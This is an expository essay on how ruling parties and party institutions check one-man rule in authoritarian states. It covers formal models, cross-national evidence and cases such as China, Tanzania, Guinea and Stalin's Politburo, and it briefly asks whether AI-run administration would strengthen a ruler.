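# Ruling parties as a check on one-man rule, and whether AI administration would weaken them

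## How power is shared in a one-party state

In a one-party state, a single party governs and keeps rivals from competing for power on equal terms. China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea are one-party states today, all under communist parties. The Soviet Union was one until 1990. Mexico came close for most of the twentieth century, when the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) let opponents stand for election but kept winning the presidency. Citizens of one-party states cannot vote the leader out. In some, though, senior party members have removed leaders, made them share decisions with a committee, or limited them to a fixed number of years in office. In others, one person has taken control of the party. The outcome depends largely on how the leader and the party's officials divide power, and on what the officials can do when the leader takes more than the agreed share.

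### Why a ruler needs other people

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research in which "no dictator rules alone" is a common observation. A dictator needs people to collect taxes, command troops and run provinces, and they expect something in return, such as a post, money or a say in policy. In the Soviet Union, these rewards included cars. The survey cites archival work by Valery Lazarev and Paul Gregory on how the state allotted cars to mid-level officials. Their work strongly suggests that the government did this mainly to secure political loyalty.

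*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009) models this dependence with two quantities. λ is the share of all political power that the ruler personally holds, and κ is the share that a government needs to keep everybody else out. A ruler whose λ exceeds κ can govern alone. Most rulers have to recruit allies who together hold the missing amount, κ − λ. If λ is 0.3 and κ is 0.5, for instance, the allies must hold 0.2. The model also assumes that the other power-holders could form a government without the ruler if enough of them agreed, which gives the allies bargaining power. Nobody can measure λ for a real ruler, but the model is still useful because it defines when a ruler becomes less dependent on others, which is when λ rises or κ falls.

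Suppose the ruler and the allies agree that the ruler will consult a committee on large decisions and step down after ten years, but the ruler then stays for an eleventh. Business partners could take a broken contract to court, but the allies can only threaten to replace the ruler. This is because, as Boix and Svolik point out, any body strong enough to enforce the agreement would itself be a check on the power that the ruler and the allies want to keep for themselves. In China, for example, a party commission oversees the Supreme People's Court and the police ministry, and the armed forces formally serve the party rather than the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing written for the US Congress.

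Rulers have some reason to fear removal by their colleagues. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) lists 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and identifies how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders, meaning people from the leader's own circle, the government or the security forces, removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32. The count leaves out leaders who died in office, lost an election or handed over on schedule, so it does not give the odds that any one ruler will fall to colleagues. It also groups army officers who seized a palace with the Soviet politicians who replaced Nikita Khrushchev at a meeting in 1964.

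### Personalization and repression

*Personalization* is the shift of power over appointments, policy and force from a ruling group to one leader. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, uses a definition from Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, under which a regime is personalist to the extent that the dictator has "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power". That extent can be low in a ruler's first year and high in the tenth.

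The measure rests on eight questions, which researchers answered for every year of every dictatorship from 1946 to 2010. Four concern the party and civilian office:

- Does access to office depend on personal loyalty to the leader?
- Did the leader create a new party after taking power?
- Does the leader control appointments to the party's executive committee?
- Is that committee absent, or a rubber stamp?

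The other four concern force:

- Does the leader personally control the security apparatus?
- Does the leader promote loyal officers or force others to retire?
- Has the leader set up a paramilitary unit or a personal guard?
- Does the leader imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial?

A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1. By this measure, leaders' personal control in the average dictatorship grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2010. It also tends to grow fastest in a leader's first years. The results for later years call for some caution, because the median leader lasted only five years, and those still in office after twenty may have lasted because they took control early.

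None of the eight questions concerns how the government treats ordinary citizens. A ruler could meet seven of them without imprisoning anyone, and the last concerns army officers. So a personal ruler can be mild, at least in principle, and a collective leadership can be very harsh. Chile's military junta, which Svolik lists among the ruling bodies with formal rules on membership and decisions, tortured and killed thousands of people. In June 1989 the Chinese leadership sent the army against protesters in Beijing. Deng Xiaoping was the most powerful leader, but he acted with other party elders.

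Personalization and repression tend to occur together, but they are distinct. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, found that personalization leads to more repression. For China, Tsai (2026), in *Reshaping the State*, draws a similar distinction, borrowed from the political scientist Wu Yushan, between the concentration of power in the top leader's hands and the party's control over society. A party that restrains its leader protects its own officials first, and any protection for citizens is indirect.

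### From the branch to the general secretary

Communist parties modeled their structure on Lenin's party in Russia, and the Chinese party has kept it. Its lowest unit is the branch, which early communists called a cell. Under the party constitution (English text in China Daily, 2023), members form a party organization in any firm, village, school, government office or army company that has at least three full members. To become a full member, an applicant needs recommendations from two members, approval from the branch and the party organization above it, and a year on probation.

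At the end of 2025 the party had 101.286 million members in 4.783 million branches, about 21 to a branch, according to Xinhua's *中国共产党党内统计公报* (2026), the yearly bulletin of party statistics. Most members are not officials. About 26 million are farmers, herders or fishers, 22 million are retired, and 7.4 million work in party and government offices. Committees for 2,775 counties, 396 cities and 31 provinces or their equivalents sit above the branches. At every level the party secretary outranks the head of the government, so a provincial secretary outranks the governor.

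The party's organizing principle is democratic centralism, under which the minority defers to the majority, lower bodies defer to higher ones, and everyone defers to the top national bodies.

| National body | Size | Who elects it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| National Congress (every five years) | 2,296 delegates in 2022 | Party organizations in the provinces, the armed forces and central offices |
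| Central Committee (meets at least once a year) | 205 full members and 171 alternates in 2022 | The National Congress |
| Politburo | 24 in 2022, 23 by April 2026 | The Central Committee |
| Politburo Standing Committee | 7 | The Central Committee |
| General secretary | 1 | The Central Committee, from among the Standing Committee |

Alternate members attend the Central Committee without a vote and fill vacant seats in the order of the votes they received. The Politburo and the Standing Committee exercise the Central Committee's powers between its meetings, and the seven members of the Standing Committee are in effect the country's top decision-makers. The general secretary convenes both bodies' meetings and presides over the Secretariat, which manages the party's central departments, so the role is formally that of a chair. The constitution reserves major decisions for committees under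 the principle of collective leadership, and Article 17 forbids any member, whatever their position, from deciding a major issue alone.

The *selectorate* is the group of people with a recognized say in choosing or removing a leader. The term comes from a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Egorov and Sonin summarize. Within the selectorate is a smaller winning coalition, whose support is enough to hold power. Its members stay with the current leader partly because a challenger might not include them. In a communist party the selectorate is mainly the Central Committee, and MacroPolo's *About The Committee*, the guide to a database of Chinese leaders, uses the term this way. China's Central Committee includes nearly every important central and provincial leader, along with key military officers and heads of state-owned companies. It has about one full member for every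 half a million party members.

### Who picks whom

In the elections shown in the table, members choose delegates, who choose leaders, but higher party bodies make most appointments. They do so through the *nomenklatura*, a Russian word for the list of posts that the party fills, and also for the people who hold them. The list includes many posts outside the party itself, in ministries, courts, universities and state firms. In China the Organization Department, the party's personnel agency, recruits and trains officials and assigns them to positions across party and state. Lower party committees do the same for the posts in their charge. An ambitious county official therefore depends on the city committee for promotion, and hardly at all on the county's party members.

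The party constitution allows this. Voting is by secret ballot, and voters may reject a candidate or write in another. But after a local committee elects its secretary, the committee above must approve the result, and between local congresses the higher committee may transfer or appoint local leaders. At the national level, the sitting Central Committee decides how many delegates the next congress will have and how party organizations will elect them, and that congress then elects the next Central Committee.

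It is harder to see how the top posts change hands. WordDisk's *CPC Politburo*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source, reports a view common among scholars that sitting Politburo members and retired Standing Committee members settle the new line-up through private talks and straw polls before the Central Committee votes. The group that now decides may be smaller. Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, took a third term in 2022. Anthony Saich observes in his chapter of *The Life of the Party*, by Chiu, Kardon and Kelly (2025), that every member of the new Standing Committee was a close associate of Xi. Seats on the larger Central Committee are not secure either. By April 2026 the party had expelled 12 of the committee's members since the 2022 congress, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

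The party constitution alone does not make clear which kind of party this is. It bans personality cults and forbids leaders to place themselves above their party organization, but it also obliges every member to uphold Xi's "core position". The *Policy brief on the 20th Congress of the CCP* concludes that the 2022 amendments served mainly to reinforce his authority. Tsai goes further and argues that party regulations in China have always bound ordinary officials and never the supreme leader. That is a strong claim, and it is hard to defend for the years after Mao, but it is a good reason not to treat a party's rules as a description of its politics. A party is *institutionalized*, in the sense that matters for restraining a leader, only if its rules and posts distribute power in ways the leader cannot change at will.

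### AI-run administration

So far, people have staffed every part of this system. *AI-run administration* means government and party work, such as drafting, deciding cases, reporting and inspecting, done mainly by AI systems instead of officials.

In an ordinary office, a woman who wants to open a small restaurant gives her application to a clerk, who checks that it is complete. A second official compares it with the zoning and fire rules, an inspector visits the kitchen, and a section head signs. Someone then files the papers and adds the permit to the monthly total reported to the city. In an AI-run office, nearly all of this is done by an agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. It reads the application, looks up the address and the rules, checks photographs of the kitchen, writes the decision, issues the permit, files it and updates the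 total. An official may remain to hear complaints.

The definition excludes a clerk who has a chatbot tidy up a letter but still decides the case personally. Some cases are harder to classify. If an AI agent drafts every decision and one official approves six hundred of them a day, the official has less than a minute for each and can hardly be said to be deciding them.

Replacing clerks with software would matter to the Central Committee, if at all, through its effect on the officials in between. A clerk who issues restaurant permits has no vote on the general secretary. But a provincial secretary has influence in Beijing partly because tens of thousands of people in the province carry out the center's orders or delay them, and the secretary can influence which they do. If software did that work on the ruler's instructions, λ in Boix and Svolik's notation would rise, and the ruler would need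 less from everyone else. If the software took its instructions from the provincial secretary instead, λ need not rise.

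## What makes a ruling party institutionalized

A provincial secretary can restrain a leader only if the post carries power that the leader cannot take back. Anne Meng (2016) defines party strength along these lines in *The Organizational Weapon*, where a party becomes institutionalized through "the creation of hierarchies, rules, and procedures" that settle who in it holds power and resources. These depersonalize the party, so that it can keep working whoever leads it. When the leader of such a party dies, the provincial secretaries and the executive committee keep their powers, which in a party without such rules would last only as long as the leader's favor.

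A leader who can write a rule can usually cancel it too. Meng therefore argues in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) that a rule binds a dictator only when it moves real power to other people. Suppose a president appoints a rival as defense minister and keeps the rival in the post for eight years. The minister promotes officers, spends a budget and does favors, and everyone in the ruling group learns who would probably take over if the president fell. Dismissing the minister in the ninth year is much more dangerous than it would have been in the first. A president who changes defense ministers every year runs little of this risk, even though the organization chart is the same.

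### What the definition leaves out

By Meng's count, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 percent of the time between 1946 and 2008. They had a legislature 85 percent of the time and a constitution 93 percent of the time. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) for three decades, had a ruling party, and so did the Mexican presidents who left office after six years. Having a party therefore cannot explain why only some rulers accept limits.

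Using her own data on rules and posts in 37 African countries between 1960 and 2005, Meng found that many dominant-party regimes had few binding rules and looked more like one-man rule. Researchers have often treated every regime classed as "single-party" or "dominant-party" as if its party were strong.

A large membership is not a much better sign that a party is institutionalized. Very few of the Chinese party's 100 million members have a say in who leads it. In Mobutu's Zaire, every citizen belonged to the party from birth. Meng's definition concerns the few senior people who might be able to stop the leader, and what they control.

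Reach into society is harder to separate, because some scholars include it in the definition. Zeng (2020), in *All Power to the Party!*, divides party strength into institutionalization and dominance. Institutionalization here covers impersonal rules, internal discipline and local branches that can mobilize people. Dominance means control over government posts and the armed forces. Zeng illustrates the combinations with four parties:

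| Party | Institutionalization | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Frelimo, Mozambique | High: three changes of leader since independence | High: control of state institutions, even after multiparty elections began |
| PRI, Mexico | High: firm customs on succession, strong at winning votes | Low: the president made policy with little input from the party |
| Cambodian People's Party | Low: Hun Sen subdued his rivals and set up his own bodyguard unit | High: control of the bureaucracy and most television |
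| Patriotic Salvation Movement, Chad | Low: no change of leader by 2020 | Low: coup attempts and large desertions from the army |

Cambodia's ruling party reached deep into society and required civil servants to pay part of their earnings into its campaign funds, but it did not restrain Hun Sen. A party's branches can even help a ruler against his colleagues. Alfredo Stroessner, the general who ruled Paraguay from 1954 to 1989, took over a party with quarreling leaders and a well-organized mass base. According to *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), he used that base to spy on fellow officers and mobilize people against them.

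Dictators may also build party branches for reasons unrelated to sharing power. The dissertation *Ruling party institutionalization in autocracies* argues that they do so to control the population when they think the main threat to the regime is internal. Meng's narrower definition is more useful for judging who can restrain a ruler, because it does not count a network of informers who report to the ruler as a limit on the ruler's power.

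Age can mislead as well. The Communist Party of Uzbekistan was 66 years old in 1991 when its own leader, Islam Karimov, banned it.

### Tanzania and Guinea

Meng's main example is Tanzania and Guinea, two African countries that looked alike soon after independence. Each had a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and elections on a fixed schedule. Julius Nyerere led Tanzania through the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), and Ahmed Sékou Touré led Guinea through the Democratic Party of Guinea (PDG).

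Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and to name the vice president as successor if a president died. Presidents kept a full cabinet of senior party figures and seldom changed the vice president, so the ruling group knew who would come next. Nyerere retired in 1985 and handed over to his chosen successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi. By the time Meng wrote, there had been four peaceful handovers, and the party, renamed Chama Cha Mapinduzi in 1977, had also survived the arrival of multiparty elections in 1995. When President John Magufuli died in 2021, Vice President Samia Suluhu Hassan took office, as the constitution required.

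Guinea's constitution had no term limit and no clear procedure for replacing a president. For more than half of his time in office, Sékou Touré had no prime minister or defense minister. The defense ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average. The National Assembly met twice a year to approve what he sent it. He died in 1984 after emergency heart surgery. Before his colleagues could settle the succession, army officers under Colonel Lansana Conté seized power, dissolved the assembly, abolished the constitution and disbanded the ruling party, the PDG, which had governed for 26 years.

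The comparison shows what Meng means, but two countries cannot prove the theory, because Tanzania and Guinea differed in many other ways, including their armies, their neighbors and the characters of their first presidents.

It also relies on government posts, namely the vice presidency and the defense ministry. In Meng's African data, the signs of "party" institutionalization likewise include a vice president or prime minister and rules on succession. This approach is reasonable where party leaders hold their power through the cabinet. It would work badly for China or the Soviet Union, where party posts outrank government ones, and a researcher would need to look at the Politburo and the Central Committee instead.

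### Mobutu's party on paper

Mobutu took power in a coup in 1965 and two years later founded the Popular Movement of the Revolution (MPR), which became the country's only legal party. Everyone was a member, the party was present throughout the country, and it lasted about thirty years. The MPR was a great success by these measures, but the definition of an institutionalized party leaves them out.

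Its officials, however, were not secure in their posts. According to Meng, Mobutu headed all the important political institutions, including the defense ministry, and decided every appointment and promotion. The political scientist Thomas Callaghy, quoted by Geddes and colleagues, wrote that the regime's personnel were "completely dependent on him for selection, appointment, and maintenance in power". Mobutu also kept rotating the members of the highest bodies. Officials who expect to move within a year or two have little time to gather followers, and their colleagues have little reason to see them as possible replacements for the president.

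In the three decades before 1997, Mobutu could purge senior people as he liked, which suggests that the MPR was weak. The regime ended when Laurent-Désiré Kabila's rebels drove him out that year, but this is weaker evidence because an invading army can destroy a well-run party too.

### Whether the party outlives its founder

While a founder is in charge, outsiders can hardly tell whether officials are obeying the party or the person. The difference becomes visible when the founder dies or leaves. Meng therefore examines whether ruling parties in all non-democratic states from 1945 onward stayed in power after their founding leaders had gone. Most did not, so institutionalized parties are much rarer than ruling parties in general, and Guinea's experience was closer to the norm than Tanzania's.

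Meng reports that 44 percent of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 were not peaceful, meaning that the old leader left or the new one came to power by irregular means. This figure covers every change of leader, including those long after the founder.

The founder test is simple and hard to fake, but it is seriously limited as a measure of restraint because a party can pass it and still be under one person's control. The Workers' Party of Korea outlived Kim Il-sung, who died in 1994, and has since ruled under his son and grandson. By 1968 Kim no longer faced challenges from inside the party, and Geddes and colleagues find that his heirs kept power just as concentrated. The test shows that a party did not depend on one particular person, but not whether anyone in it could have said no to that person.

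The test also gives its answer late. Nobody could have applied it to Guinea before 1984.

Meng's results on durability are mixed. In her 2016 study of 37 African countries, she found no evidence that regimes with more institutionalized parties lasted longer. In her 2020 book, which looks at limits on the executive more broadly, she argues that institutionalization is key to how long regimes last. The disagreement matters less here than in research on regime survival, because a party could restrain its leader for fifteen years and then lose power, or stay in power for seventy years under a series of tyrants.

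### Party age and private investment

People invest less when they expect the ruler to take the proceeds. Gehlbach and Keefer (2007) argue in *Investment Without Democracy* that an institutionalized party makes a ruler's promises more believable to its own members, because they learn when the ruler mistreats one of them and can resist together.

No data set recorded such arrangements across many countries, so they used the age of the ruling party as a stand-in. They gave two reasons. Rules and shared expectations take time to establish, so older parties are more likely to have them. Parties that have them are also harder to remove, so they are more likely to last.

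The study covers periods of non-democratic rule between 1975 and 2004. Private investment was higher by about one percentage point of GDP when the ruling party was ten years older. Median private investment was about 12.5 percent of GDP, and the median party was about ten years old. The estimate for foreign investment was less than a third as large and not statistically significant, which fits the theory fairly well, since foreigners are not party members. Older parties were also associated with lower risk of expropriation and less corruption in six of eight tests.

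Gehlbach and Keefer found that the number of years a leader had been in office had no significant effect on investment once their analysis included the ruling party's age. When they left the party's age out, the leader's tenure appeared to matter. Earlier researchers who credited long-serving dictators with protecting property may have been attributing to them an effect of their parties.

Age is still a poor guide to how institutionalized any single party is, as the paper's main case shows. The Chinese Communist Party was 45 years old in 1966, when Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution and used the Red Guards, who were outside the party hierarchy, to attack his opponents inside it. The party was only twelve years older in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began to rebuild it.

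By Gehlbach and Keefer's account, the party changed its rules by ending lifetime tenure, setting criteria for promotion and having officials' colleagues help evaluate them. It also sent confidential news reports to more people. Under Mao, only the central leadership received the most sensitive ones, but in the 1980s provincial leaders began to get them too. Officials could now see more easily how the leadership was treating others like them.

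A later paper by the same two authors, *Private Investment and the Institutionalization of Collective Action in Autocracies* (2012), introduced three new measures of whether members of a ruling group can act together against the ruler. Private investment was again higher under more institutionalized parties. These findings suggest that party members trusted the ruler's promises, but are only indirect evidence that the members could have enforced them.

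### Who gets the jobs

If a party's rules restrain its leader, the leader should get a smaller share of offices and money than an unrestrained ruler would. In *Party Institutions and Authoritarian Power-Sharing*, Zeng (2018) notes that researchers had rarely tested this, and tests it for offices in China under Hu Jintao, general secretary from 2002 to 2012.

Formally, Hu could not fill provincial posts alone. The Politburo Standing Committee, whose meetings he convened and chaired, was supposed to hear the Organization Department's report on each candidate, discuss it and decide by simple majority. Zeng recorded who sat on the standing committees that run China's 31 provincial-level units from 1992 to 2014. Each committee has about 10 to 15 members. He counted as Hu's supporters those who had worked in the central or provincial offices of the Communist Youth League, which Hu once led.

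Hu's people held about 8 percent of the top two provincial jobs, party secretary and governor, in 2002 and 34 percent five years later. Their share fell around the end of his term. Zeng estimates that Hu's time as general secretary raised their share of provincial committee seats overall by about five percentage points, after allowing for differences between provinces in wealth, population and other factors.

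Hu's followers did not, however, become more likely to get posts in the richer provinces, and their gains were smaller in the more populous ones. Zeng concludes that Hu had "constrained supremacy": he could promote followers, but his colleagues kept them from taking over the provinces that mattered most.

This evidence is closer to the question than investment figures, because it concerns something the leader wants and colleagues might refuse. But the refusal is inferred, since the meetings were secret and nobody outside knows which candidates Hu proposed. Youth League officials had also been gaining provincial seats since about 1995, when Hu was already the likely successor, so not all of the rise came from his becoming general secretary. The study covers only one leader in one country and does not examine money. It also does not compare Hu with an unrestrained ruler, so it does not show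 whether his supporters' share was small by the standards of dictatorships.

### Parties built before they took power

When a sitting dictator creates a party, it starts with people the dictator chose, whereas a party that fought an insurgency or organized strikes for twenty years before taking power has its own leaders, habits and loyalties. Geddes and colleagues argue that this difference shapes what happens later. They study what the "seizure group", meaning the people who take power and their organized supporters, was like before it governed.

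Unity matters most in their account. A disciplined party can bargain with the new leader as one body, much as a labor union gets better terms than its members could separately. When a group is split into factions, the leader can make a deal with each and play them off against each other. If one faction loses its ministries, the others are more likely to take over those ministries than to defend the faction.

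Geddes and colleagues report that their statistical tests support this argument. They also compare six long-lived regimes on the 0-to-1 personalism score. The first dictators of Indonesia, Paraguay and Syria began with more personal power than the first communist leaders of China, North Korea and Vietnam. None of those three dictators had to bargain with a united party, because Indonesia's Suharto had no party of his own until a few years after he seized power, and the parties in Paraguay and Syria were deeply divided.

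The early years matter because a leader who wins the first dispute over appointments has more supporters in place for the second. Among first dictators, those with scores in the top third during their first three years stayed in office for an average of 14.7 years, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third.

Zeng finds a similar result for all autocratic ruling parties in power between 1940 and 2015. Parties that came to power through revolution tended to be the strongest, and those that sitting dictators created the weakest.

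A leader can still come to dominate a party that predates his regime, as Mao and Kim Il-sung did with their communist parties. Meng's comparison of parties in 34 African countries is also in tension with Zeng's findings. She found that parties that had fought wars of independence were no more institutionalized, on most dimensions, than those that had sought independence peacefully. The parties that had fought did seem less vulnerable to coups. The findings differ partly because Zeng counts discipline, local branches and control of the army as institutionalization. A war can give a party control of the whole country while also producing a hero whom nobody in the party dares to oppose.

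### Weak leaders and binding rules

The main difficulty with all of this evidence is that a leader's strength may affect whether the party gets binding rules in the first place. Meng argues that only weak leaders, who face a real danger of removal, have a reason to accept such rules, because they need to give up some power to win support. Strong leaders, on this account, can buy support as they need it and avoid being bound.

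Leaders who are bound by rules differ from those who are not, in ways that could by themselves explain how they behave. This is a *selection problem*. Suppose, for example, that one new president depends on five faction leaders, any three of whom could remove her, and she accepts a permanent vice president and a two-term limit. Another led the independence movement, has no serious rival and accepts neither. Ten years later, the first president has consulted widely and the second has jailed his critics. The first might have behaved the same way without the rules, because she was weak.

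Meng's data suggest that stronger leaders institutionalize less. She could not observe strength directly, so she inferred it from how leaders came to power. Those who had led independence movements or founded their parties, and so were harder to remove, were significantly less likely to have a stable vice president or prime minister. They were also less likely to add succession procedures to the constitution.

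Nyerere does not fit this theory neatly. He led TANU to independence, which should make him a strong leader, yet Tanzania adopted its term limit and succession rules while he was president. Perhaps the rules constrained him little, since he had governed for more than twenty years when he retired and the limit mainly affected the presidents after him.

Gehlbach and Keefer control for the leader's years in office, the length of the period of authoritarian rule and political instability. They also check whether investment could be keeping parties alive. If it were, a party's age at the end of a period should be more closely related to investment than its age at the start. Instead, each year of age at the start went with 0.096 percentage points more investment, against 0.072 for age at the end. This makes it less likely that investment explains how long parties last. The analysis does not rule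 out weak leaders as an explanation, because years in office are a poor measure of strength. A weak leader can last a long time because the factions cannot agree on anyone else.

The study of Hu Jintao has the same problem. If Hu was a weaker politician than his predecessor or successor, his followers might have failed to get posts in the big provinces whatever the rules were.

Geddes and colleagues have a better answer because they use traits that existed before the dictatorship, when the ruler did not yet have state power to shape the party. This removes one version of the problem, in which a strong dictator takes office and then weakens the party. But future rulers can shape their parties while still in opposition, and a disciplined party may pick a leader who is easy to control. In the latter case, the party still causes the restraint, but its rules after taking power may add little.

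Another way to study institutionalization is to look at a regime's later leaders. They inherit rules they did not negotiate, so their own weakness cannot explain why the rules exist. Geddes and colleagues find that power tends to be somewhat more evenly divided under later leaders than under the first. Even so, the people choosing a successor may prefer someone weak.

Initial weakness and the rules could both constrain a leader. A weak president who has to give rivals lasting control of the army or the budget may never become strong. Separating the two effects would require comparing leaders who began equally weak, some with such arrangements and some without. None of these studies makes that comparison cleanly.

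Uzbekistan shows that a leader who starts out weak can quickly gain power, and that giving a rival a high post may not prevent it. Regional clans put Karimov in charge of the republic's Communist Party in 1989 because they distrusted one another and thought they could control him. Geddes and colleagues recount that he had to make his most dangerous rival prime minister and then vice president. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, he banned the party, seized its assets and set up a new one under himself. He then abolished the vice presidency and arrested some of the vice president's allies. The other clans did not defend them. Karimov ruled until he died in 2016.

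*Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (Kaire 2022) measures the capacity of senior officials to act against a ruler in 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017. This capacity equals the power the officials share plus that power multiplied by their cohesion, which is higher when they represent fewer separate interests. If shared power is 0.6 and cohesion is 0.5, the result is 0.6 + (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.9. With no cohesion it falls to 0.6. With no shared power it is zero however united the officials are, and North Korea is close to this case.

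Kaire also cites Miguel de la Madrid, Mexico's president from 1982 to 1988, who recalled that his power kept growing as new political groups entered the regime, because the old guard saw that he had other options. Uzbekistan's clan leaders had considerable bargaining power, including control of oil, banks and the cotton trade, but Karimov could take them on one at a time.

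## How officials can hold a ruler to the rules

When Karimov abolished the vice presidency, he undid an arrangement that the clans had forced on him, and he suffered no consequences. A rule binds a ruler only if breaking it is likely to hurt him more than keeping it. No court will punish him, so the main deterrent has to be the *threat of removal*, the prospect that officials acting together would replace a leader who takes more power than agreed. The threat must also be believable, because a ruler can ignore officials who could not carry it out or who would end up worse off by trying.

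For this reason, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, distinguish sharing power from handing out benefits. Saudi citizens, for example, get well-paid public jobs and in return do not organize politically. This is not power sharing, because the jobs give nobody a way to punish the king for ending the arrangement.

Sharing power requires enforcement, and Meng and colleagues describe two types, both with drawbacks. The ruler can let a committee control part of the agenda, but where institutions are weak, the ruler can take that control back. The ruler can instead let an ally command troops, but an ally who can punish a broken promise can also overthrow a ruler who has kept every promise. Rulers therefore share power only under fairly narrow conditions. The allies must be able to punish a ruler who refuses to share power and willing to leave a ruler who agrees alone,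 and the ruler must be willing to accept the smaller share.

### Contested and established autocracies

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a ruler who can use the top post to take power from allies, who can deter this only by threatening a coup. The allies see only part of what the ruler does, and a coup is dangerous even when the ruler deserves one, so they will not stage one over every suspicious dismissal. This lets the ruler try to take more power. Some rulers lose office in the attempt, while others succeed several times in a row, and each success makes a later coup harder.

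The result is one of two kinds of regime. In a *contested autocracy*, the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, so he has to keep sharing power with them. In an *established autocracy*, the ruler has gathered so much power that the threat is no longer credible, and the allies are in effect his employees.

The distinction helps explain why some dictators fall within months and others last for decades. A contested ruler is in some danger every year, while an established one has little to fear from colleagues and is more likely to leave through death, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion. Svolik's 2012 book cites Saddam Hussein, who established a personal autocracy and stayed for decades until an American-led invasion removed him. The book also cites China for its regular changes of leader. That was fair at the time, but it does not fit Xi's third term.

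Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of regime a country has. A ruler who faces no coup attempts may be keeping a bargain with strong allies, or may not need to bargain.

### What a committee adds

If the threat of force decides matters in the end, it is not obvious why a politburo or legislature would make any difference. Boix and Svolik answer this by first working out when allies would rebel, then adding a committee to the model.

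As before, λ is the ruler's own share of all power, κ is the share a government needs, and the allies supply the difference. People outside the ruling group hold 1 − κ. A rival government that leaves out the ruler must therefore win over allies who hold 2κ − 1, which is (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ) of the allies' combined power.

Boix and Svolik assume that each ally hears privately, and a little inaccurately, what a challenger is offering. An undecided ally considers every level of support for the rebellion, from none to all, equally likely. If the rebellion needs half the allies to defect, this ally expects it to fail half the time. The smallest offer that would tempt the ally equals the fraction who must defect multiplied by the sum of the reward for loyalty and the loss from punishment. The table sets that fraction, κ, at 0.6 and both the reward and the loss at 1.

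| Ruler's own share of power (λ) | Share held by allies | Fraction of allies who must defect | Smallest tempting offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% | 2.0 |

As the ruler's share, λ, rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a challenger has to offer two and a half times as much and win over every ally instead of fewer than half. Above 0.4, a rival government is impossible because everybody else together holds less than the required 0.6. The ruler still needs allies to govern until λ passes 0.6.

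The committee matters because the ruler knows things that the allies do not. In the model, only the ruler sees whether a year has produced any benefits to share. When the ruler reports a bad year, the allies cannot tell a crisis from theft. To deter theft, they have to threaten rebellion whenever they receive nothing, even if the ruler is honest, so any crisis can bring the government down. Regular reviews of revenue and spending, or a council that must hear about major policies, let the allies check the ruler's report and threaten rebellion only over real breaches. The ruler also benefits, because admitting to a bad year is no longer dangerous.

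How much this helps depends on three quantities: *a*, the fraction of a good year's benefits that the ruler owes the allies; *g*, the chance of a good year; and φ, the chance that a rebellion succeeds. Cheating pays now, while keeping the bargain pays later. The ruler keeps the bargain only if a dollar next year is worth at least this fraction of a dollar today:

- without a committee, *a* / (*a* + φ(*g* − *a*))
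- with a committee, *a* / (*a* + φ*g*(1 − *a*))

Suppose the allies are owed 40 percent, four years in five are good, and a rebellion succeeds half the time. The threshold is then 0.67 without a committee and 0.63 with one, so a ruler who values next year's dollar at 65 cents keeps the bargain only if there is a committee. If the chance that a rebellion succeeds falls to 0.2, the thresholds rise to 0.83 and 0.81, and the same ruler cheats even with a committee because the threat of rebellion is too weak.

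The model assumes that committees reveal everything, which overstates their usefulness, because a real general secretary can often decide what a committee gets to see. In the model, a ruler who starts out stronger needs fewer allies and gains less by cheating them, so extra power does not always make cheating more attractive.

### Shared expectations or the balance of power

Myerson (2008), in *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, also starts from a leader who must make believable promises to the captains who won power for him. Boix and Svolik group this work with theories in which institutions help mainly by maintaining a norm of acting together. On that view, a rule that everybody knows lets each supporter know when the others will also turn against the leader. If the leader's rule is limited to ten years, for example, the first day of the eleventh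 is an obvious moment to act.

Boix and Svolik accept that this is possible but doubt that it decides whether a rebellion happens, because the stakes are so high. They think officials look mainly at who has the power to win and what each side is offering. They seem right about a ruler who controls the police and the army outright, since knowing the date of the breach would not help officials much. When the two sides are more evenly matched, a clear rule could well decide whether officials rebel, because each official's chances depend on what the others do.

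Officials' expectations of the party also matter. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a power-sharing deal is credible only if the party really controls access to political posts and its members expect it to last. A 45-year-old deputy governor who expects to be a minister at 55 has a reason to support the party's rules now. That reason disappears if the leader starts filling ministries with relatives or the party looks likely to collapse within five years. Magaloni adds that a dictator has an interest in upholding such a system because it makes conspiracies and coups less likely.

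### Stalin's Politburo

The Soviet Politburo is a useful test because its formal rules stayed essentially the same while the balance of power changed. According to Boix and Svolik, the Politburo decided key questions collectively from 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, and its members generally followed the rules on membership, agenda and voting. By the purges, Stalin had become too powerful for his colleagues to remove. From then on he made the main decisions with four to eight people he picked himself. He chose when and where they met, and the meetings were often late at night and left no record.

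Two later episodes support the view that the balance of power caused this. During the Second World War, Stalin had to let his associates run their own parts of the government, and they regained some independence. He attacked several of them soon after the war. Between 1950 and 1952, his health declined and he was often away from Moscow. The rest of the group met formally without him, with fixed membership and agendas, 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952.

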